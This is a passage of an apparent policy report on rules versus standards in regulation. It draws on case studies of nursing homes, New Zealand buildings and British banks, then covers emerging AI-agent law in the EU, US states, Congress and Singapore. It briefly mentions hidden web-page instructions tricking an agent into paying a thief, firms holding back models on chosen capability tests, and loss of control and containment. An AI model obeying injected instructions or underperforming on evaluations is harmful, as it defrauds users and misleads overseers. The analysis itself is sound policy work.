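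Braithwaite and Braithwaite watched more than 100 inspections to find out why. Nobody could keep 500 rules in mind, and one American inspector admitted to using about a tenth of them repeatedly. Inspectors tended to form a general impression of a home and then look for a rule to cite, so two people who saw the same problem could cite different rules. One team passed a home on every dietary rule because its food problems looked too serious to investigate in the time available. A dietician went back two weeks later and failed the home on many of those rules. Australian teams had few enough standards to discuss each one and explain their grade to the home's managers.

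Braithwaite and Braithwaite concede that their conclusion may be wrong, because the samples were small and all the studies had flaws. They also warn that inspectors can be consistent without being right, as when they all overlook the same problem. American inspectors systematically checked how staff gave out medicines and often found error rates of 10 percent or more. Australia's initial inspections consistently missed this problem.

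### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules in 1993 with a performance-based code, partly to encourage innovation. A builder could still follow the old technical standards, which served as a safe harbour. The builder could also propose another design, and the local council or a private certifier would decide whether it was likely to meet the code.

Over the next few years, Mediterranean-style houses became popular. Layton, in *Regulating the Building Industry*, describes how they failed. They had no eaves. A continuous skin of plaster or fibre cement covered the timber frame, usually with no gap between them to let water drain, and the timber was often untreated. New Zealand is wetter than the Mediterranean, and its wind drives rain into cracks. Water got in, couldn't get out, and rotted the frames.

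PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes had failed and that repairs would cost NZ$11.3 billion. Other estimates of the cost go as high as NZ$33 billion, or 18 percent of a year's national output, according to *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience*. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, report that many people see the affair as a "canonical example" of how not to do performance-based regulation.

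The repair bill overstates the cost of changing the law, because some of these houses would have leaked under the old rules as well. Layton cites the political scientist Peter May, who pointed to similar failures in British Columbia and the United States under quite different regimes. May thought, though, that New Zealand's old regime would probably have caught the problem before it became a crisis. After allowing for the leaks that would have happened anyway, for inflation and for the delay before owners paid for repairs, Layton reduces the cost to about NZ$1.4 billion in 1991 terms. He calculates that the new code could have paid for itself if it made building about 1.8 percent more productive.

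That threshold is too low, because Layton discounts the repairs to their value in 1991 but not the building work he compares them with. Discounting both in the same way raises the threshold to roughly 3.5 percent. His figure also leaves out illness caused by mould and stress. The reform may still have paid for itself, but that is less likely than he suggests.

Mumford (2011), in *Best Practice Regulation*, points out that the leaking houses broke the code. The required result was right, but the people applying the code wrongly predicted that these designwould achieve it. Committees of technical experts had previously revised the building standards gradually. Under the new law, councils, certifiers, designers and builders had to make much harder judgements, and they lacked the expertise to do so. Nobody systematically checked how the new materials performed once people were living in the houses.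 NZ Herald reports that some of the claddings had been accredited in other countries and did badly in New Zealand's weather.

Lawsuits didn't fill the gap. Many of the responsible firms had gone into liquidation or disappeared by the time owners sued, which often left the council as the only defendant able to pay. Under a later settlement scheme, the government and the council could each pay a quarter of the repair costs if the owner agreed not to sue them. A 2009 government review found that many designers thought it was the builder's job to meet the code, while builders thought it was the council's.

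New Zealand tightened the system in 2004 without going back to prescriptive rules. Mumford's longer study, *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, describes the new regime as still performance-based but more conservative. Anyone approving building work now needed accreditation, which required an assessment of their technical competence. Some years later, 69 councils and no private certifiers were accredited.

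### British banks before 2008

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised banks until 2013, called itself a principles-based regulator. Its rulebook began with 11 broad principles, but Black (2010) notes in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* that several thousand pages of rules lay beneath them.

In September 2007 customers queued to withdraw their savings from the mortgage lender Northern Rock, and the government nationalised it early the next year. *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms* reports that the FSA's internal auditors found its supervisors had paid too little attention to how the bank made its money and had failed to record key meetings. The FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, admitted that the supervision fell below an acceptable standard. But he thought it "impossible to judge" whether better supervision would have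 changed the outcome, according to Langton (2008), *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*. The FSA's board reaffirmed its support for principles, according to Insurance Age's *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock*.

A broader verdict came a year later in *The Turner Review* (2009), by the FSA's new chairman, Adair Turner. He blamed a belief that markets correct themselves and that managers know best. Supervisors had checked that banks had proper systems and seldom challenged their strategies. The review also compared four countries:

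| Style of supervision | Badly hit by early 2009 | Less affected by early 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| More intensive and rule-based | United States | Spain |
| Less intensive | Britain | Canada |

Turner found no clear link between style and success. A bank the size of Citibank had more than 30 staff from one American regulator on its premises at any time, while a big British bank had none permanently. Banks failed in both countries. Spain's place in the table didn't last, since it needed European help to rescue its banks in 2012. Turner had an interest in showing that Britain's approach was no worse than others, but the American failures are hard to dispute.

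He tentatively attributes the two successes to particular requirements. Canada capped banks' borrowing relative to their capital and required insurance for mortgages with a deposit below 20 percent. Spain made banks set money aside in good years. These are largely prescriptive rules, but Canada combined its rules with a fairly light style of supervision, a mix that a single label for the whole country would hide.

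Black describes a more revealing contrast inside the FSA. The agency enforced its principle of treating customers fairly quite aggressively against firms that sold financial products to the public. It made them test their sales staff with mystery shoppers and prove that customers got fair results at every stage. It was far more deferential to the big banks in their wholesale business. The regulator and the general approach were the same in both markets, but London was competing with New York for wholesale business, and politicians were pressing the FSA to be less intrusive.

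### What broad standards seem to need

These cases suggest four conditions for a broad standard to work.

| Condition | Australian nursing homes | New Zealand buildings | British banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable regulator | Yes, for visible problems | No | Weak on banks' business models |
| Shared professional knowledge | Yes | Little about the new designs | Yes, but mistaken |
| Quick feedback on harm | Usually | No, the rot was hidden for years | No, the risks looked profitable until the crisis |
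| Solvent defendants | Not tested | Often only the council | No, taxpayers rescued several banks |

Shared knowledge makes a standard predictable, but it can also lead everyone to the same mistake. In Australia, 93 percent of nursing directors had taken a course on the standards, and their ratings of their own nursing homes agreed with the inspectors' ratings 92 percent of the time. Bankers and their regulators also shared an understanding, but it was wrong. In 2006 the International Monetary Fund reported that the spread of credit risk to more investors had made banks more resilient.

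Three cases can't show that all four conditions are necessary, but the conditions are a reasonable starting point for thinking about AI agents, which only partly meet them.

Shared professional knowledge is probably the weakest. Nurses have a common training and broadly agree about what neglect looks like. People who build agents need no licence. Bryan Choi objects that software developers have no agreed practices for a court to apply, and his objection is stronger for a product that changes every few months. Regulators' capability varies, and the CFTC was cutting staff shortly before it took up the question of trading agents.

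How quickly feedback arrives depends on the task. A customer will notice a wrong purchase on her next card statement, and the agent's software can record every step that led to it. But an agent could give slightly bad pension advice for decades before anyone notices, much as the timber rotted behind the plaster. Even when harm appears quickly, somebody has to collect the reports of it.

Large developers and banks can pay for most of the harm they are likely to cause. A small firm that adapts a free model often can't, and it may no longer exist when the claim arrives. Where several companies contribute to one agent, each can assume that safety is another company's job, as New Zealand's designers and builders did. If only one of them can pay, the others have less reason to be careful.

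On the whole, regulating AI agents is more like regulating New Zealand's buildings than Australia's nursing homes. The main exception is simple, frequent transactions, where mistakes show up within days and a bank backs the payment.

### How one form turns into the other

The form of a law also changes over time, sometimes without amendment. Precedent can turn a standard into a rule, as Korobkin's example of the "habitable" apartment showed, and official guidance does so faster. In both cases, the pressure for more precise rules comes largely from people who have to comply. Black argues that if a regulator punishes every minor breach of a principle, firms will demand precise rules to protect themselves, and the principle will no longer function as a principle.

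Over about 25 years, American nursing-home regulators split broad standards into narrower ones, then split those again. Homes that failed a broad standard complained that similar homes had passed, and their trade associations asked for tighter wording. Consumer groups also wanted tighter wording because they thought vague standards were unenforceable, and legislators and lawyers distrusted the inspectors' discretion. According to Braithwaite and Braithwaite, the changes gave inspectors more discretion, because they could choose which of several overlapping rules to cite.

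Officials relax rules because applying them strictly sometimes defeats their purpose. A Chicago inspector found a man and a woman in adjoining rooms that shared a toilet, which the rules prohibited. Neither could use the toilet, and moving either would have been upsetting. The inspector let it pass but warned the managers that a colleague might not. Exemptions such as Zoox's relax rules openly and attach conditions. For the exempted company, an official's judgement replaces part of the general rule.

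Labelling a regulator's approach as principles-based or rules-based at one date can mislead. Professional Adviser's *FSA signals move away from principles approach* interpreted Turner's review as a shift towards rules. The following year, Black found that the character of the rulebook had not changed. The FSA had stopped trusting bank managers, with Sants saying that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles", and it had hired more supervisors.

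### What a better study would look like

A better study would follow the same product into several jurisdictions and track each legal requirement separately. For each requirement, researchers would record its form, the dates the company applied and received clearance, and any guidance or exemption. They would update the record every year, since the form may change. They would also need to measure harm against a local human baseline.

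The date a company applied matters because it separates delay by officials from the company's own decision to wait or go elsewhere, as with Waymo in Germany.

Comparing requirements within one jurisdiction would remove much of the influence of location, damages and politics, since they are largely the same for every requirement there. If open-ended requirements were regularly the last to be met, as Germany's approval of operating areas may turn out to be, that would be fairly good evidence that they cause delay. It wouldn't be conclusive, because lawmakers tend to use standards rather than rules for dangers they don't understand, so the delay may come from the difficulty of the problem instead of the form of the law.

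The best remedy is to compare how different places handle the same danger. ChestLink, the software that reports normal chest X-rays, is a good case to study because the product and its EU-wide certificate would be the same in each country, so researchers could observe what difference the national rules make.

Researchers could also use the nursing-home study's method and give two authorities the same safety case without letting them confer. Braithwaite and Braithwaite knew of almost no such test for any other kind of business inspection. The test would be cheap compared with a road trial, and it would show how well a company can predict what it must do to meet an open-ended requirement.

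## Do the laws now written for AI agents use rules or standards?

Legislators wrote few of the new AI statutes with agents in mind. The statutes cover large models, software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, and defective products, so an agent may fall under several or none. Across these statutes, lawmakers generally specify which companies must comply and how soon they must report problems, but mostly leave someone else to decide how safe the system must be.

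### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. It classes software as high-risk if its maker intends it for certain uses, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets credit. The maker must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, overrule it and halt it with a stop button or something similar. This duty is a standard, because how far the measures have to go depends on the risk, the context and the system's autonomy.

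The same article also contains a prescriptive rule. When software identifies someone by their face from a distance, in most cases nobody may act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it.

Better machines would strain the two provisions in different ways. Suppose an agent takes 5,000 steps in an hour. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need almost 14 hours to check them. The oversight duty would still apply, but nobody could meet it by reading the output, and the Citigroup trader who dismissed 711 warnings suggests that people asked to try would approve steps without checking them properly. The two-person rule would still be easy to follow, but it might stop being useful if software became better at recognising faces than the people who check it.

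The EU AI Act's term "intended purpose" can be unclear when applied to AI agents. A general-purpose agent that books travel isn't high-risk. If a shop manager tells it to rank job applicants, the manager may have changed its purpose and taken on the legal duties of its maker. But if the manager only tells the agent to fill a vacancy, and the agent decides by itself to rank the applicants, the Act doesn't make clear who changed the purpose.

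The Act presumes that a general-purpose model, the kind that agents run on, poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model isn't dangerous despite its size, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model that is. The threshold therefore works much like the Californian speed limits that a driver can rebut with evidence.

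The threshold was a poor guide to capability even before these duties began to apply in August 2025. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that did about as well on common tests as the leading American models of the time. Its published figures imply that training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. The Act's drafters had foreseen this kind of problem and let the Commission raise or lower the number without new legislation. When the Commission designates a model below the threshold, it may also consider how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use, which is about as close as the Act comes to describing an agent.

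Official guidance has also dealt mainly with models. The Commission's 2025 guidelines explain which developers have to comply, but don't settle when an agent counts as high-risk. A voluntary code of practice from the same year does call for developers to test the largest models with the kind of tools they will have in use. Such testing matters because access to a browser and a payment card lets a model do harm it otherwise couldn't.

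### Duties that waited for technical standards

An engineer can't test software against the EU AI Act's phrase "effectively overseen", so the Act relies on European technical standards to supply the detail. A company that follows an official technical standard is presumed to meet the matching legal duty. The standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline for finishing these standards.

The EU then postponed the duties, partly because companies needed the standards and guidelines first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those built into products have until 2 August 2028. The amendment took about eight months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before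 the first of the old deadlines (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). Other parts of the Act kept their August 2026 date, including the full enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator (ComplexDiscovery).

The delay resembles those in Germany and Britain, where nobody had settled in advance what would satisfy an open-ended requirement either. It also gives the technology more time to change. If committees finish a standard on human oversight in 2026, they will have written it with that year's agents in mind, but companies will not have to comply until the end of 2027.

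### Liability for software from 9 December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive is due to apply from 9 December 2026. It holds makers strictly liable for harm from defective products, and it expressly treats software as a product. (Free software that someone develops outside any business is exempt.)

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts decide what that test requires after the harm, as they do with a standard of care, but they judge the product rather than the maker's conduct. They must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold. A maker that still controls a product through updates also remains responsible for defects that an update introduces or that a missing safety update leaves in place. But a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so a rival's new release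 can't by itself make an older agent unlawful to sell.

Hardly any of this wording depends on how capable the software is. The list of harms could be a bigger problem, because it covers death, injury, damaged property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. A family may have a claim against the maker if an agent deletes their photographs, but a customer has no claim under the directive if hidden instructions on a web page trick the agent into paying a thief, even though many people will use agents to make payments. The Commission also proposed EU rules on negligence claims involving AI but dropped them in 2025, so national law still governs those claims.

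### What became of "reasonable care"

California nearly enacted a standard of care for AI developers. In August 2024, its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. Supporters pointed out that negligence law already required reasonable care of anyone whose conduct might hurt people.

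Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected mainly to its numerical thresholds rather than its standard of care. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. State legislators nevertheless kept the thresholds and moved away from the standard. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that by July 2025, bills in several states were focusing more on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

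Colorado enacted a duty of reasonable care in May 2024. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the act covered AI that made, or was a substantial factor in making, important decisions in fields such as employment, housing and health care. Developers and the businesses that used their systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". The act listed practices, such as risk management programmes, that created a presumption of reasonable care, which gave companies something close to a safe harbour.

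The duty never took effect. Businesses complained that it was too broad and uncertain. The legislature tried twice to amend the act before it succeeded, and the second attempt only postponed the act to 30 June 2026, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state in spring 2026 and, CFO Dive reports, called the term "algorithmic discrimination" unconstitutionally vague. A court struck down Montana's speed law on the same kind of argument, but no court had to decide whether xAI was right. The governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026.

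According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the replacement removes the duty of care and the yearly impact assessments but keeps duties of disclosure and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. It covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences important decisions about people (Byte Back, 2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* says that it applies from 1 January 2027 and that the attorney general must write rules clarifying the disclosures by that date. In early December 2026, neither the old duty of care nor the new law's duties were in force in Colorado.

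Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares the new approach to the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which gives Americans rights over their credit records. Such duties should remain workable as AI advances, because a company can tell an applicant that software influenced a decision however capable the software is. But disclosure doesn't improve the decision, and the privacy group EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the legislature removed important safety and testing requirements. Reasonable care may still matter outside the statute. Goodwin expects businesses to adopt recognised AI governance standards anyway, so that they can show they took reasonable care.

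### Companies that write their own rules

California replaced SB 1047 with a different kind of law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must follow it. New York's RAISE Act, as first passed in June 2025, contained a standard that would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature bring it closer to SB 53, and the amended version does not include the prohibition.

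These laws require a safety plan but don't set a level of safety. A published framework works much like a safety case, except that no regulator has to accept it and the company alone decides what to promise in it. A cautious company that promises a lot therefore takes a bigger legal risk than one that promises little. Even so, *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, points to signs of a consensus around published frameworks.

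The two states differ more over reporting. The table adds the federal FRONTIER Act, in the version that its sponsors introduced in July 2026.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | FRONTIER Act (July bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | Not enacted |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty for breaking the reporting duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation per day |

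These are prescriptive rules, and a company can follow them without a lawyer's opinion once it knows what counts as an incident, which is harder to determine for agents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that both states define a catastrophic risk by the harm from a "single incident". California sets the line at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If copies of one faulty agent took $60 from each of 20 million people, the loss would be $1.2 billion, but a developer could argue that it came from 20 million separate incidents.

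California's legislators expected their definitions to go out of date. By January 2027, a state department must begin reviewing them every year and recommending changes. It can't make the changes itself, so an outdated number stays in force until the legislature acts.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI by early December 2026, but members had put forward three serious proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

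The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. It relies on private verifiers that the government would license. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. The verifier would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweighed the remaining risk, given the probability and size of each.

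The test resembles Judge Hand's formula but is less strict. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $100 billion and an expected catastrophic loss of $10 billion, and a $1 billion precaution would halve that loss. Under Hand's formula, the developer has to take the precaution because it costs $1 billion and reduces the expected loss by $5 billion. Under the July bill, the model passes without the precaution because its benefits already exceed its expected loss. As models become more useful, the bill's test gets easier to pass at any given level of danger.

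Another weakness is the bill's threshold, again 10^26 operations, which the regulator would have to review at least every two years but could only raise. The regulator must consider improvements in efficiency, although these would normally be a reason to lower the number. If the computing needed for the same performance fell by two-thirds each year, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model with about 10^25 operations in two years, and the law would not cover the new model.

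The drafters took more care over the verifiers. Applicants for a verifier's licence must explain how their methods will keep up with the technology, and the regulator must revoke the licence if the methods become obsolete. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom promotes independent verification, welcomed this approach in a statement published by Capitol Releases: "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work."

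The bill went from discussion draft to introduction in seven weeks, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. The July text treated loss of control as something for developers to report. A month after the bill's introduction, one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add provisions on keeping models contained, following an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a ban on new state duties in the areas the bill covered, but Trahan's revised version no longer uses that ban to displace stronger state laws.

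The MONITOR bill, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. In summer 2026 OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, and the Center for American Progress quotes an Axios report from 8 July that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. Officials were able to begin this practice without a statute, but companies have no written criteria for what officials will accept.

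The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, could also require a company to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain specified levels of human oversight.

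Unlike a limit on size, a limit on growth doesn't go out of date when models improve. But officials would need a reliable way to measure capability, and a company could hold back its models on the chosen tests while they improved elsewhere. One sponsor, Celeste Maloy, promises companies "clear rules", while another, Sara Jacobs, calls the bill "built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Both could be right if CAISI writes the rules and revises them promptly.

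Hashim and colleagues consider time the draft's biggest problem, because most of its measures would start only after 18 months. The July version of FRONTIER would also have taken about 18 months if the regulator used all its allotted time. It gave the regulator 180 days to write the licensing rules and didn't require companies to hire a verifier until a year after the first verifier got its licence. Meanwhile, a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

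Speed also depends on staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a similar plan for assessments before release would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the people and tools to keep up with every model. It suggests that, with roughly five frontier laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. That favours SAFE's design over the other two, as long as Congress pays for the evaluators.

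### Who supplies the content

The table sorts the main provisions by form, and by who decides what they require in practice.

| Provision | Form | Who supplies the content | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: effective human oversight | Standard | Standards bodies, makers and authorities | Before sale |
| EU: two people confirm a face match | Prescriptive rule | Legislature | In the text |
| EU: extra duties above 10^25 operations | Presumptive rule | Legislature, with revisions by the Commission | In the text |
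| EU: liability for defective software | Open test of safety | Courts | After harm |
| Colorado: disclosure of automated decisions | Prescriptive rule | Legislature and attorney general | Before use |
| California and New York: safety framework | Prescriptive duty to publish, open content | The company | Before release |
| FRONTIER: benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Standard | Licensed private verifiers | At least every six months |
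| MONITOR: approval before release | Licence | The regulator | Before release |
| SAFE AI: safety standards, limits on growth | Prescriptive rules under a broad power | CAISI | Before and after release |
| SAFE AI: unintended actions | Liability | Courts | After harm |

Of these requirements, only the EU's duties for the largest models and California's framework applied to anyone on 5 December 2026. Both use a compute threshold to decide who has to comply, and that wording is the most likely to fail when developers find ways to train models with less compute.

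Neither requirement applies to a small firm that builds an agent on another company's model, unless the firm changes the model enough to count as a developer itself. These firms are the least able to pay for the harm they cause. The laws that already bind them and their customers are mostly older ones.

### Contracts and agency

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every American state except New York has adopted, recognises contracts made by "electronic agents". It defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing it. Two such programs can make a binding contract even if no human knew about it. A federal statute of 2000 also protects contracts made through electronic agents if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

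The drafters assumed that a program would stay within its preset instructions, but they added an official comment that AI might one day produce programs able to learn and act autonomously, and that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly. The wording has therefore lasted even as programs have become far more capable, partly because the statute only had to settle whether a contract existed, not whether the program had behaved sensibly.

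The statute is less helpful when the program makes a mistake. A woman who types 100 instead of 10 on a shop's automated website may be able to cancel the order if the site gave her no chance to correct it. If her agent makes the same mistake, that protection doesn't apply, and she has to rely on the general law of mistake.

Singapore's highest court showed how awkward that can be in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading program sold one currency for another at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, and the program's owner sued. Whether the mistake voided the contracts depended on what the party that gained from it had known. A program doesn't know anything, so the majority looked at the state of mind of the programmer who wrote it, and upheld the contracts. This was reasonable for software that followed fixed instructions.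 But the developers of a modern agent may never have thought about the product, the price or the seller, so there may be no relevant state of mind to examine.

The UN trade law commission's 2024 model law on automated contracting includes a standard that countries can choose to adopt. Under it, a seller can't hold a buyer to an automated action that the buyer could not reasonably have expected, if the seller knew or should have known this. A court could apply this standard to an agent of any ability. But the more kinds of purchase people let their agents make, the harder it will be to prove that one was unexpected.

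The law of agency is less relevant to AI agents than its name suggests. It binds people to deals that others make on their behalf with their authority. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law says that a computer program can't be an agent in this sense, and that programs are "at present" instruments of the people who use them. A company that lets software negotiate is therefore using a tool, and would find it harder to argue that the software exceeded its authority than that an employee did.

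In 2022 the chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and when Moffatt claimed the money, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$800 including costs. The decision binds no other court, but the tribunal was able to apply an ordinary standard of care to a new technology about 15 months after the conversation, without any change in the law.

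### Singapore's guidance for agents

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which is non-binding guidance. It advises companies to limit in advance which tools and data an agent can reach, give each agent an identity so that its actions can be traced, and make named people accountable for it. It also advises them to test agents before release, introduce them gradually, and tell users what the agents can do.

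The framework also advises companies to require a person's approval at certain points, for example before a payment or a deletion that nobody can undo, but lets them decide which actions need it. This advice will probably be the first part to need revising, because a person who has to approve hundreds of steps a day will soon stop reading them, a danger the framework acknowledges. The authority can change the text at any time without asking parliament.

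A company can ignore the advice without penalty. The advice could still carry some legal weight in a negligence suit, since courts may consider official guidance when they decide what a careful company would have done. A company whose agent emptied a customer's account without asking anyone would then have to explain why it thought approval was unnecessary.

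## How can a law on AI agents be drafted to outlast the systems it was written for?

A statute takes much longer to change than Singapore's guidance, and there is now some evidence of how far the technology may advance in the meantime.

### How fast the systems are changing

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying the developer Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR's staff examined performance data on released and unreleased models, reviewed computing and staffing figures, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, which *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives as March 2024 to October 2025. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent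 of the speed-up to AI helping with the research.

The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Much of the remaining evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. The research group Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of AI capability has sped up since 2024, but warns that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are hard to check. A shopping agent does both kinds of task, since it is easy to check whether it paid the right price but harder to check whether it chose well.

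The EU published its draft AI Act in April 2021 and adopted it 38 months later, in June 2024. If progress is now twice as fast, a law that took as long today would be adopted after more than six years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. METR's lowest and highest figures give a range of three and a half to nine years' worth.

Legislatures can be quicker. In 2026, the EU amended the Act in about eight months, but the amendment mainly postponed deadlines, which is easier than agreeing on new duties.

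Regulators who see only released models will also probably learn of an acceleration after the company does. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had hardly changed, but the unreleased models rule that out.

### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad duties for the developers of the most advanced models, such as keeping risk to an acceptable level. Regulators would oversee compliance closely, perhaps from permanent desks in the developers' offices, and write more specific rules as good practice emerged.

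Drafters can choose the level of detail separately for each requirement. A law can already list the information that developers must report, but a law against misuse should set a goal, such as how well a model must resist prompts meant to bypass its safeguards. In 2024, most work on making models refuse harmful requests relied on training with human feedback, but newer research suggested that changing a model's internal representations might work better. A statute that required training with human feedback would have discouraged developers from using the newer method.

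American nuclear regulation developed in the opposite direction, from specific rules towards principles. But the military had developed the technology, so nuclear regulators began with more expertise than the industry, whereas AI regulators begin with less.

Schuett and colleagues assume that it is much easier to judge a company's safety practices than to specify them. That is plausible, but New Zealand's building councils only had to judge designs and still lacked the expertise to do it. A government that adopts principles before it hires engineers who can judge compliance could repeat that mistake.

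They also assume that developers can cope with legal uncertainty because they are few and worth billions. This doesn't hold for a five-person firm that builds a shopping agent on another company's model. They want a lighter regime for less risky systems, so their proposal would leave many agents to other laws. They accept that rules may be better where adequate safety measures already exist and legal certainty is important. Spending limits for agents seem to fit that description.

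### Laws that expect to change

*Adaptive Regulation* (Schrepel, 2026) uses the history of the EU AI Act to dispute the view that broad wording is enough because courts can interpret a general term to cover machines that nobody foresaw. The 2021 draft avoided narrow technical terms and classified software by its purpose. Then, in November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could discuss a diagnosis, write a poem or produce computer code. Such a model had too many purposes to fit into a single category under any reading of the draft, so lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose models, which they could do only because they hadn't yet adopted the Act.

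This is good evidence that broad categories go out of date, but weaker evidence against a broad duty. A duty to take reasonable care doesn't classify products by purpose, so ChatGPT would not have made it unworkable. But such a duty still has to apply to somebody, and its wording can fail to cover anyone, as with California's "No person shall drive" when a car has no human driver.

Schrepel assessed eight EU digital laws against 14 criteria for how well they can adapt. Nearly all schedule reviews, typically every three to five years. According to a shorter article, *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (Schrepel, 2025), about three-quarters require someone to collect data on the law's effects. But only the European Commission can start a revision, and it can usually decide not to.

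He would separate a law's essential parts, which only the legislature could change, from technical details that officials could update quickly. Companies would send regulators data in a form that software can read. A review would start automatically when a measure such as the number of harmful incidents passed a set level, and member states that together have 35 percent of the EU's population could also demand one. Regulators in related fields would coordinate their changes.

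An automatic trigger makes it harder for officials to ignore bad news, but companies that supply the data could delay a review by reporting less. Even a review that starts on time can change nothing. Schrepel himself warns that constant revision would make it hard for businesses to plan, and that regulators can't observe the products that a law kept companies from launching.

### Licensed private regulators

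In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose a way for regulation to draw on expertise that governments lack. The government would set an outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, and license private regulators that could show their methods achieved it. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete for their business. The FRONTIER bill's private verifiers are similar.

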